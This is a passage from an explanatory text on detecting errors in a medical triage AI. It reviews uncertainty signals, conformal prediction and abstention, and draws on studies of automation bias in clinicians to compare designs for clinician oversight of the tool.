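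The remaining signal is a measure of how unusual the patient is. Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data, such as an ECG with a loose electrode or a child in a department for adults. Toma and Yusupov recommend an automatic alert when a patient's values fall outside the ranges in the training data. A more refined measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

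Here x is the patient's list of measurements, μ is the average list in the training data, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. If the measurements are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of their squared distances from average, with each distance measured in standard deviations. If the woman's heart rate is 0.5 standard deviations above average and her age is 0.25 below, d² is 0.31. If both measurements follow bell curves, about one patient in 20 would have a d² above 6, so she is very ordinary by this measure.

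A diagnostic AI can be right about an unusual patient. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance is meant more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than wrong answers. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a test on general images, scores based on the model's confidence detected errors at least as well as scores that included a distance. But all the images in that test resembled the training data, so it could not show whether distance helps with unfamiliar images.

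### How a shortcut defeats them

Suppose the woman's low score comes from the shortcut described earlier, the faint pattern of the ECG machine at the triage desk. None of the four signals would then produce a warning. The margin is large because the pattern pushes her score well below the threshold. Five models trained on the same records would probably all learn the pattern and agree. Shifting her tracing slightly leaves the pattern in place. She also looks ordinary compared with the past patients, because a tenth of them had no chest pain and most of that group's tracings came from the same machine.

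Disagreement between models reveals variance, the part of the error that changes from one training set to another, but it can't reveal mistakes that models learn from every training set.

A model can also miss a disease with high confidence because it learned mainly from obvious cases. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (2026) describes a model that recognised every image of diabetic eye disease in its own test data. It missed the disease in all 457 images from another source, giving none a probability above 0.17. Most of its training images showed advanced disease, and the new images also had different colours.

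Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, found a possible shortcut in a network that detects collapsed lungs. They trained it on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, and tested it on the Boston images in MIMIC-CXR. Heatmaps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the network's 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on 26 images and a visual reading of heatmaps.

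The team also tested whether a correction called temperature scaling, fitted at the original hospital, would make the confidence scores safer. It divides the log-odds of every score by a number T and, like the recalibration described earlier, leaves the order of the scores unchanged. At Stanford, the best values of T were between 0.75 and 0.82, which pushed scores towards 0 and 1 and so made outputs look more certain. When the team applied these values in Boston, the average confidence of wrong outputs rose for both networks and both diseases, for example from 70% to 74% and from 83% to 86%. With a T of 0.75, the woman's score would fall from 0.08 to 0.04.

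*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why a confidence score can miss an unusual image. A network turns an image into hundreds of internal features and then reduces these to a score. Changes in the features that cancel out in this reduction don't affect the score, even if they would have shown that the image was unusual. The paper's method checks whether some of the features the score neglects are typical of the predicted class. It matched or improved error detection, measured by AUROC, in 379 of 385 tests on shifted images. The tests used general images, and the method would still miss an error when a patient's features are typical of the wrong diagnosis.

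### Confidence and saliency maps at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report the most complete test of these signals at new hospitals. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH hospital, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per image. Radiologists had agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from written reports and contained more errors.

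When thresholds set at the NIH were used at Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1% for fluid in the lung tissue and from 41% to 14% for an enlarged heart. Its AUROC for both findings still stayed above 0.82. The transformer detected no fluid. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so each network made a different mix of errors at each hospital.

Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong. The margin was the best single signal for telling correct flags from wrong ones in five of the six combinations of network and site, with an AUROC of 0.646 to 0.685. The exception was the convolutional network at Stanford, where agreement between the image and its mirror image scored slightly higher than the margin (0.616 versus 0.607). Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points. In Hanoi, for example,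 the convolutional network's share fell from 57% to 42%.

The margin detected missed findings better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84, because many of them had scores just below the threshold. It would not help a patient like the woman, whose score was far below the threshold.

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether saliency maps could improve on the margin. A reader might expect these heatmaps to highlight the wrong place when the output is wrong. The team measured this with what it called anatomical enrichment:

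enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, enrichment is 1.5. Highlighting spread evenly over the image gives 1. The team fitted one error detector on NIH patients using the margin and the mirror-image comparison, and a second that also used enrichment. The last column shows how much enrichment changed the AUROC for detecting wrong flags:

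| Site | Network | Flags that were wrong | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 64% | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 66% | 0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 47% | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 49% | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 57% | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 63% | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 anywhere. In Hanoi, the maps made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated highlighting had been wrong slightly more often, after allowing for the other signals, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. But such flags were right more often in Hanoi, probably in large part because the mix of findings was different.

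Wrong and correct flags both usually had highlighting in the chest. For the convolutional network, the map should provide little evidence independent of the network's score, because the unclipped map, summed over the whole image, is proportional to that score minus a constant. The map shows where the evidence for a finding came from, and strong evidence for a false finding also tends to lie in the chest.

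Local labels made the maps only partly useful. When the team refitted the detectors on each site's own labels, enrichment still didn't help with wrong flags, but it raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations outside the NIH. This analysis was exploratory, and the team thinks a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset thresholds. The study tried only one way of summarising a map, and another might work better. No radiologists read the maps, so the study didn't test whether explanations help clinicians resist a wrong output.

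### Better results from groups of models

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the advanced scores consistently beat the probability the model gave its own answer.

Models trained separately from the tool may do better because they are less likely to share its mistakes. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used five of their own models to check a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Their method needs only the tool's outputs, so a hospital could use it on a product whose workings the manufacturer keeps secret. On 2,919 CT scans, the results were:

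| Agreement with the tool | Tool correct | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| Fewer than five | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Flagging every case where at least one of the five models disagreed with the tool caught 454 of the tool's 592 errors, or 77%. In the other 138, all five models repeated the tool's mistake, mostly because the bleeding was extremely subtle or something else on the scan looked very much like blood.

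A hospital that reviewed every scan without unanimous agreement would have to recheck 45% of all scans. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter limits for a warning. When the tool reported no bleeding, they issued one only if all five models disagreed with it. Such a monitor adds less to a negative result when the disease is rarer. If 30% of patients had a bleed, checking the flagged cases would raise accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with false warnings in 1.1% of cases. If only 5% had one, the gain would be 0.41%, with false warnings in 1.4% of cases.

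The best recent results come from Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. They studied a model already in use that outlines the liver on CT scans. The model consists of five versions trained on different portions of the data. For each pair of outlines, the team calculated how much of the two surfaces lay within 2 millimetres of each other, and they issued a warning if the average across all pairs was too low.

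This method caught all 13 failures among 400 patients at the team's own centre and all five among 100 patients from elsewhere, whose scans came from 69 sites in seven countries. The model's ordinary confidence score caught seven of the 13 and two of the five. The method also wrongly flagged 12% of the good outlines at the centre and 23% of those from elsewhere.

The method caught all 18 failures, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 81%. The team also needed 52 known failures from another 400 patients to set the warning threshold, and a hospital might have to repeat that work after an update. Outlining an organ is probably an easier task for this method than diagnosis, because it can compare five versions' outlines at thousands of points on a liver's surface but would have only one score to compare across five versions of the triage tool.

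### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The hospital needs n past patients with known diagnoses who took no part in training. For each of them, software calculates how badly the model did:

error score = 1 − the model's score for the true diagnosis

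It sorts the error scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k as the cut-off q:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of errors the hospital will accept. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at least 1 − q. The guarantee is that

probability that the set contains the true diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient comes from the same source as the past ones, her error score is equally likely to take any position among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls within the first k positions is then at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This bound holds for any model, although a bad one will produce large sets.

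With 999 past patients and an α of 10%, k is 900. The triage tool gives the right answer for 90% of patients, so the 900th error score is about 0.5. A diagnosis then enters the set only if the tool's score for it is about 0.5 or more, so the set usually contains only the tool's own answer. If the hospital asks for 95% (an α of 5%), the error cut-off might rise to 0.8. Patients whom the tool scores between 0.2 and 0.8 for a heart attack would then get both "heart attack" and "no heart attack", which means the tool can't distinguish between the two. The woman, who scored 0.08, would still get only "no heart attack".

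The guarantee holds in both cases because it is an average over patients. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis, could be 94% for nine-tenths of patients and 54% for the rest (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%). Similarly, the triage tool's single answers are right for 90.5% of patients with chest pain and 85.5% of those without it, but for only 45% of those having a heart attack without chest pain.

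The guarantee also covers only the recorded diagnosis, so a set that repeats a doctor's mistake counts as correct. It no longer applies if the new patients' data differ from the past patients' data, for example because the hospital has replaced its ECG machines.

### Guarantees for groups and for individuals

A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group of concern. For heart attacks without chest pain, it would use only the 100 such attacks on record. With α at 10%, k is 91, so the cut-off is the 91st-highest score among those attacks. "Heart attack" stays in the set for anyone without chest pain who scores at least that high. If the cut-off is 0.06, the woman's score of 0.08 is above it, and her set now contains both diagnoses.

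If the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier examples, this would send about 470 of every 1,000 patients without chest pain to a doctor, in addition to the 135 the tool already flags. About 2.3% of the roughly 390 patients the tool still cleared would be having a heart attack, slightly above the hospital's limit of 2%. Guaranteeing that the sets will include 90% of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk among cleared patients is low.

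The method is crude when groups are small. With ten atypical attacks on record, k is 10, so the cut-off depends entirely on the attack with the lowest score. With eight, k is 9, which is more than the number of attacks, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to include "heart attack" for everyone in the group.

Dividing patients into ever smaller groups cannot give each person her own useful guarantee unless one makes assumptions about the data. Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved versions of this result for measurements so fine that no exact combination is likely to recur. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every exact combination, whatever the true relationship between measurements and disease. For practically every patient, however healthy she looks, its set must include "heart attack" and "no heart attack", each with a probability of at least 90%, which makes the sets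 almost useless.

This is because the records contain nobody exactly like the woman. Without assumptions, we can't rule out that people with exactly her age, pulse and ECG are exceptions to every pattern in the data. Doctors routinely assume that similar patients have similar risks. This is usually sensible, but a guarantee based on that assumption is only as reliable as the assumption itself, and a model that leaves out chest pain will treat patients as similar when they aren't.

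### Withholding doubtful outputs

Once the hospital has a warning signal, the tool can abstain, withholding its output and passing the patient to a clinician. Abstaining more often leaves fewer errors among the remaining outputs but creates more work. The table shows this trade-off for the 8,200 unflagged patients in the running case. The calculation uses the same bell curves as before and assumes that everyone whose output the tool withholds gets an early troponin test that finds any heart attack.

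| Outputs withheld | Extra patients to test | Attacks found | Still missed, chest pain | Still missed, no chest pain | Residual risk, no chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 6.4% |
| Closest 7% to the threshold | 560 | 32 | 24 | 44 | 5.5% |
| Closest 24% | 1,940 | 67 | 7 | 26 | 4.0% |
| Closest 45% | 3,690 | 86 | 2 | 12 | 2.6% |
| Everyone without chest pain | 865 | 55 | 45 | 0 | No outputs left |

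Abstention based on the margin mostly helps patients with chest pain, who were already at low risk. Even if the tool withheld nearly half its outputs, the risk for unflagged patients without chest pain would exceed 2%. If a shortcut had lowered their scores further, the results would be worse.

Withholding outputs just below the threshold picks out the same extra patients that a lower threshold would flag. But withholding them lets the hospital give these doubtful cases a blood test and keep the 10-minute rule for patients flagged at the original threshold.

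The simple rule in the last row needs about 16 extra tests for each heart attack it finds, compared with 18 to 43 for the others. In a department that sees 40 patients a day, it adds three or four tests a day, while withholding the closest 24% adds about eight. Doctors there already see about seven flagged patients a day. The rule works because validation had shown which group the tool performs badly for, which can't be seen from the tool's confidence. It doesn't catch any of the 45 missed attacks with chest pain, so a hospital might combine it with a narrow band below the threshold.

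Breast screening provides a real example of abstention. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from a radiologists' society, describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 past mammograms. They used half of the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read everything else. The measure of uncertainty was entropy, which for a probability p is

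entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and is greatest when p is 0.5. The AI was certain about 38% of the mammograms, so radiologists had that many fewer to read. The number of women recalled for more tests barely changed (23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 when two radiologists read every mammogram), and neither did the number of cancers found (6.6 and 6.7). The AI's AUROC was 0.96 where it was certain and 0.87 where it wasn't. It would still have cleared, with certainty, one 52-year-old woman whose cancer the screening programme had found.

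These are strong results, but nobody acted on the AI's decisions, so a trial could turn out differently. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the AI probably saved less work on their mammograms. Verboom also says, in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on mammograms with uncertain AI results. Passing a case to a clinician therefore doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, particularly if the cases passed on are the difficult ones.

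The extra work also depends on how long it takes to settle a doubtful case. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms (12.4%) for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer, or about one per 122 reviews. A stricter setting would have required 896 reviews and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The load was tolerable because about 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. An emergency doctor can't settle the woman's case in a minute, because it requires a troponin test and probably a second one to see whether the level is changing.

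## Designing clinician oversight that catches the tool's errors

Passing a doubtful case to a clinician helps the woman only if the clinician assesses it more accurately than the tool did. Of 100 patients having a heart attack without chest pain, the tool misses 55. Suppose that an experienced clinician at the triage desk would miss 30 without the tool, and that a patient sees a doctor at once if either the tool or the clinician raises the alarm. If their errors are independent, the clinician misses the same 30% of the cases the tool misses, so both miss 16.5% of the patients (55% × 30%).

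Now suppose that the clinician relaxes when she sees no flag and catches only 30% of the tool's misses. Together they miss 55% × 70% = 38.5%, which is more than she would have missed without the tool. In general, as long as she acts on every flag:

share missed by both = share the tool misses × (1 − share of those misses that the clinician catches)

| How the clinician's misses relate to the tool's | Share of the tool's 55 misses she catches | Attacks both miss, of 100 |
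|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 16.5 |
| Some overlap, because some attacks are hard for anyone to spot (a correlation of 0.3) | 58% | 23.3 |
| Complete overlap: the tool misses every attack that she misses | 45% | 30 |
| She defers to the tool | 30% | 38.5 |

If the tool doesn't influence the clinician, overlap can at worst make it useless, because she still catches the 70 attacks she would have caught alone. The pair can do worse than the clinician alone only if the tool changes her mind about an attack she would otherwise have caught.

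Even full independence might not quite be enough to meet the hospital's 2% limit on residual risk. With 16.5% of heart attacks missed, the hospital would only just meet that limit at a specificity of 90%. If the clinician also raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, the combined specificity falls to 81%, and about 2.2% of the patients whom neither flags are having a heart attack.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

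Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had supplied them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

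Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. These drops probably exaggerate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures and the experiment had no readings without suggestions for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

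A randomised study from the same year did include a baseline without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also got a heatmap of the part of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

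| What the clinician saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but the study rules out the idea that showing clinicians which parts of an image influenced the model is enough for them to correct its errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from an experiment with an ordinary model. In it, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from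 adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Heatmaps also often point to the wrong place. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked. Explanations may help developers more than nurses. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) shows how a team can use explanations before release to check that a model relies on sensible clinical factors, but concludes that they can't assure safety alone.

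### Missing prompts and fluent advice

The woman's nurse saw a screen without a flag, rather than a false alarm. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to that situation. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The team had chosen the images so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14.

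On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If a clinician at the triage desk were affected in the same way, she and the AI together would miss 55% × 61%, or about 34%, of atypical attacks, compared with the 30% she would miss alone.

The false marks did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those healthy women with the AI and 21% without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that a missing mark is the more dangerous error. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes them as saying that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the AI had marked nothing in the right place. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. Another possible explanation is that readers were less willing to recall anyone in the second round,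 which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The readers had little practice with the AI, and it was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic.

Marks on an image can also improve a radiologist's search. Hall (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI. With the AI, they looked longer at the diseased areas and their AUROC was about 4% higher, although sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly.

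A language model's advice can mislead doctors even when they have had training and consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

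After adjustment, the physicians with flawed advice scored an average of 14 percentage points lower across all six cases (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the drop in the other three was about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be the benefit of good advice.

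Experience seems to protect clinicians from some errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had produced false findings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. But the NHS readers were experienced too, and they still missed cancers when the AI did. Experience may help clinicians dismiss a false mark they can inspect, but not help them notice that a mark is missing.

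Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A second human opinion therefore also loses some of its value if the person giving it has already heard the first person's conclusion.

### Skill when the tool is off

Clinicians who get used to a tool might also become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres began routinely using AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced.

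They found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after statistical adjustment.

Patients weren't assigned at random, so the fall in the detection rate may not mean that the endoscopists had come to rely on the marks, though that is the obvious explanation. Sánchez lists changes over time, the season and the mix of patients as alternatives. The mix of patients seems the most serious. Once a centre has the AI, the patients examined without it may no longer be typical, and if they had fewer adenomas, the rate would fall without any loss of skill. The study also can't show whether a loss of skill would last.

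Hospitals have to weigh the possible loss of unaided skill against what the AI adds when it is on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which a similar system raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A unit that almost always has the AI available might reasonably accept some loss of skill. An emergency department can't assume its tool will be available that often, because it will sometimes be down and, if the safety case excludes patients without chest pain, nurses will have to assess those patients without help.

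Sánchez proposes regular checks of clinicians' unaided performance but concedes that nobody knows how often to do them. A unit would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one. Smaller units would have to pool their results or use test cases with known diagnoses.

### The evidence from breast screening

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

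In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
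| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, are the best available count of what screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

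AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12% cut, but chance could easily produce a gap of 11 cancers. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, accounting for two thirds of the improvement. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast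 cancer.

These results are still much stronger evidence than the reader experiments, because radiologists used a real tool on women whose health was at stake. The AI's mistakes presumably swayed some of the radiologists, but its help appears to have made up for this over the whole population.

Given the Michigan figures, both findings could be true. If an accurate model adds 2.9 points and a biased one subtracts 11.3, clinicians do better on average as long as biased output affects fewer than about one case in five. A tool's rate of biased output can be well below that limit overall but far above it in one group, as the triage tool's is for atypical attacks. A trial that reported only the average could therefore show a benefit while patients like the woman did worse.

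### Why an emergency department is different

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with such tasks for this reason, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This hypothesis fits the results of a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without.

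The triage nurse is worse off than either group because the tool gives her no spot to inspect and no argument to follow. To find out whether the tool was right not to flag the woman, the nurse has to assess her from the beginning.

Triage is also organised differently from screening. MASAI's readers were specialists doing one task on standard images, and a second specialist read the riskiest ones. A triage nurse sees patients with every kind of complaint while others wait. The tool also depends on what she types, so if she leaves out a patient's breathlessness, she and the tool make the same mistake. A screening programme can count its interval cancers, but an emergency department may never hear about a heart attack diagnosed at another hospital.

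Alerts can help in emergencies. Sánchez cites a randomised trial at four American stroke centres in which software checked scans for blocked brain arteries and messaged the whole team. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner among 243 treated patients. But the trial measured how fast staff treated patients, so we can't learn from it how much attention they paid to patients without an alert.

### Four ways to divide the work

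The hospital can choose when the clinician sees the tool's output and what the output is allowed to change. To compare the options, suppose there are 1,000 patients without chest pain. A full assessment at triage takes five minutes, a quick look takes one minute, writing down an opinion takes half a minute and settling a disagreement takes two minutes. The clinician's specificity is again 90%.

| Design | Atypical attacks missed, of 100 | Clinician time per 1,000 patients | Main weakness |
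|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without the tool | 30 | 83 hours | No check on the clinician |
| Clinician records a view first, then sees the tool's output | 16.5 | 95 hours | She may revise a correct view |
| Tool as second reader, visible only when it objects | 16.5 | 86 hours | She may relax because she expects an objection |
| Tool sorts: full assessment if flagged, quick look if not | 38.5 | 26 hours | The tool's misses get the least attention |
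| Tool decides alone | 55 | None | Nobody catches the tool's misses |

If the clinician records her view first, the tool can't influence it, and the hospital can later check how often the tool changed her mind. She might still move a patient back to the ordinary queue after seeing no flag. The hospital can prevent this with a rule that the tool may make a case more urgent but never less. The rule causes more false alarms, with the clinician and the tool together sending 171 of the 900 healthy patients to a doctor, compared with 90 for either alone.

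Sánchez also recommends forming an opinion before consulting the AI, but there seems to be no trial that compares this order with the reverse. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians proposed a plan for a patient with chest pain and then consulted an AI. The researchers randomised whether the patient in the video was a white man or a Black woman, so the trial wasn't designed to measure the effect of the order.

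With the tool as second reader, the nurse sees its output only when it flags a patient she has put in the ordinary queue. Assuming independence, it flags about 95 of her decisions per 1,000 patients, and 13 or 14 of those patients are having a heart attack, a tolerable one in seven. This design takes less time than the first, and no screen displays a reassuring "not flagged". But the absence of a flag can also reassure staff, as the NHS readers' results suggest, so they need to be told plainly that the tool will not flag most of their mistakes with atypical patients.

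Of the designs that keep a clinician involved, sorting saves the most time, and MASAI shows that it can work. But in MASAI, a specialist gave even low-risk mammograms a proper reading. The quick look in the table catches only 30% of the tool's misses, the same share as the clinician who defers. If a nurse only glances at the patients the tool hasn't flagged, either of the two previous designs becomes sorting, whatever the protocol requires.

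Letting a tool decide alone can be the right choice when it is accurate in every important group and its errors are slow to do harm. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system detected eye disease with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, without a specialist checking the images. The triage tool's 45% is far below both figures.

For patients without chest pain, the hospital should use the tool as a second reader or not at all. For patients with chest pain, where the tool catches 95% of heart attacks, using it to sort patients could be reasonable if the department is short of staff.

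The hospital can test its choice before launch, using written histories of heart attacks that the tool missed, mixed in with many ordinary cases. Ten nurses each read eight of the missed heart attacks, four with the tool's output and four without it, and the cases shown with the output vary from nurse to nurse. That gives 40 readings of each kind, about enough to detect a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of heart attacks the nurses catch. The number of readings should be somewhat higher in practice, because readings by the same nurse tend to be similar. Nurses will probably also think more carefully in a quiet test room than they would at the desk.

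### When human review makes an accurate tool worse

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it, so on those cases the model would have served a patient better without the doctor. One possible cause is algorithmic aversion, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes as rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm. Clinicians could reject the triage tool's correct flags for the same reason. The tool catches 95 of 100 typical heart attacks, but if clinicians could cancel its flags and wrongly cancelled one in ten of those, only 85 or 86 would still be caught.

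This argument deserves more weight than it usually gets, since "a clinician always makes the final decision" sounds safe whether or not it is. But the trial used only six written cases, and the researchers didn't measure why physicians failed to benefit. They may have rejected good advice or asked the model poor questions. The comparison between the model alone and physicians who had only their usual resources was also a secondary analysis, with a wide confidence interval (the model scored 2 to 30 points higher).

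More importantly, the argument applies to a tool that is better than the clinician, but the triage tool is better only for some patients. A clinician who cancels flags for patients with chest pain will probably do harm. Among patients without chest pain, the clinician misses 30% and the tool 55%, so deferring to the tool will do harm. A single rule about who has the last word would be wrong for one of the groups.

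If the tool and the clinician can each raise an alarm and neither can cancel the other's, human review can't lower the tool's sensitivity, and the tool can't lower the clinician's unless it makes her less attentive. Doctors still have to deal with the false alarms, so the rule works only while they can see every flagged patient within the agreed 10 minutes. If they can't, someone has to be able to cancel flags, and it should be a doctor who has seen the patient and the ECG.

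Some reviews achieve nothing in either direction. Sánchez observes that a requirement for a "human in the loop" can be met by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. A nurse who has 10 seconds per patient and must click "confirm" provides that kind of oversight, although the hospital's records will look as if a clinician had checked every case. (They may also make her look responsible if something goes wrong.)

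### What the nurse needed when the woman arrived

The nurse should have seen the woman's symptoms and ECG and entered her own judgement before the tool showed any output. The screen should then have shown something like "No result. This tool misses more than half of heart attacks without chest pain. Order a troponin test." Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. In the woman's case, that would have helped only if the screen had shown the 6.4% for patients without chest pain instead of the overall 1.2%.

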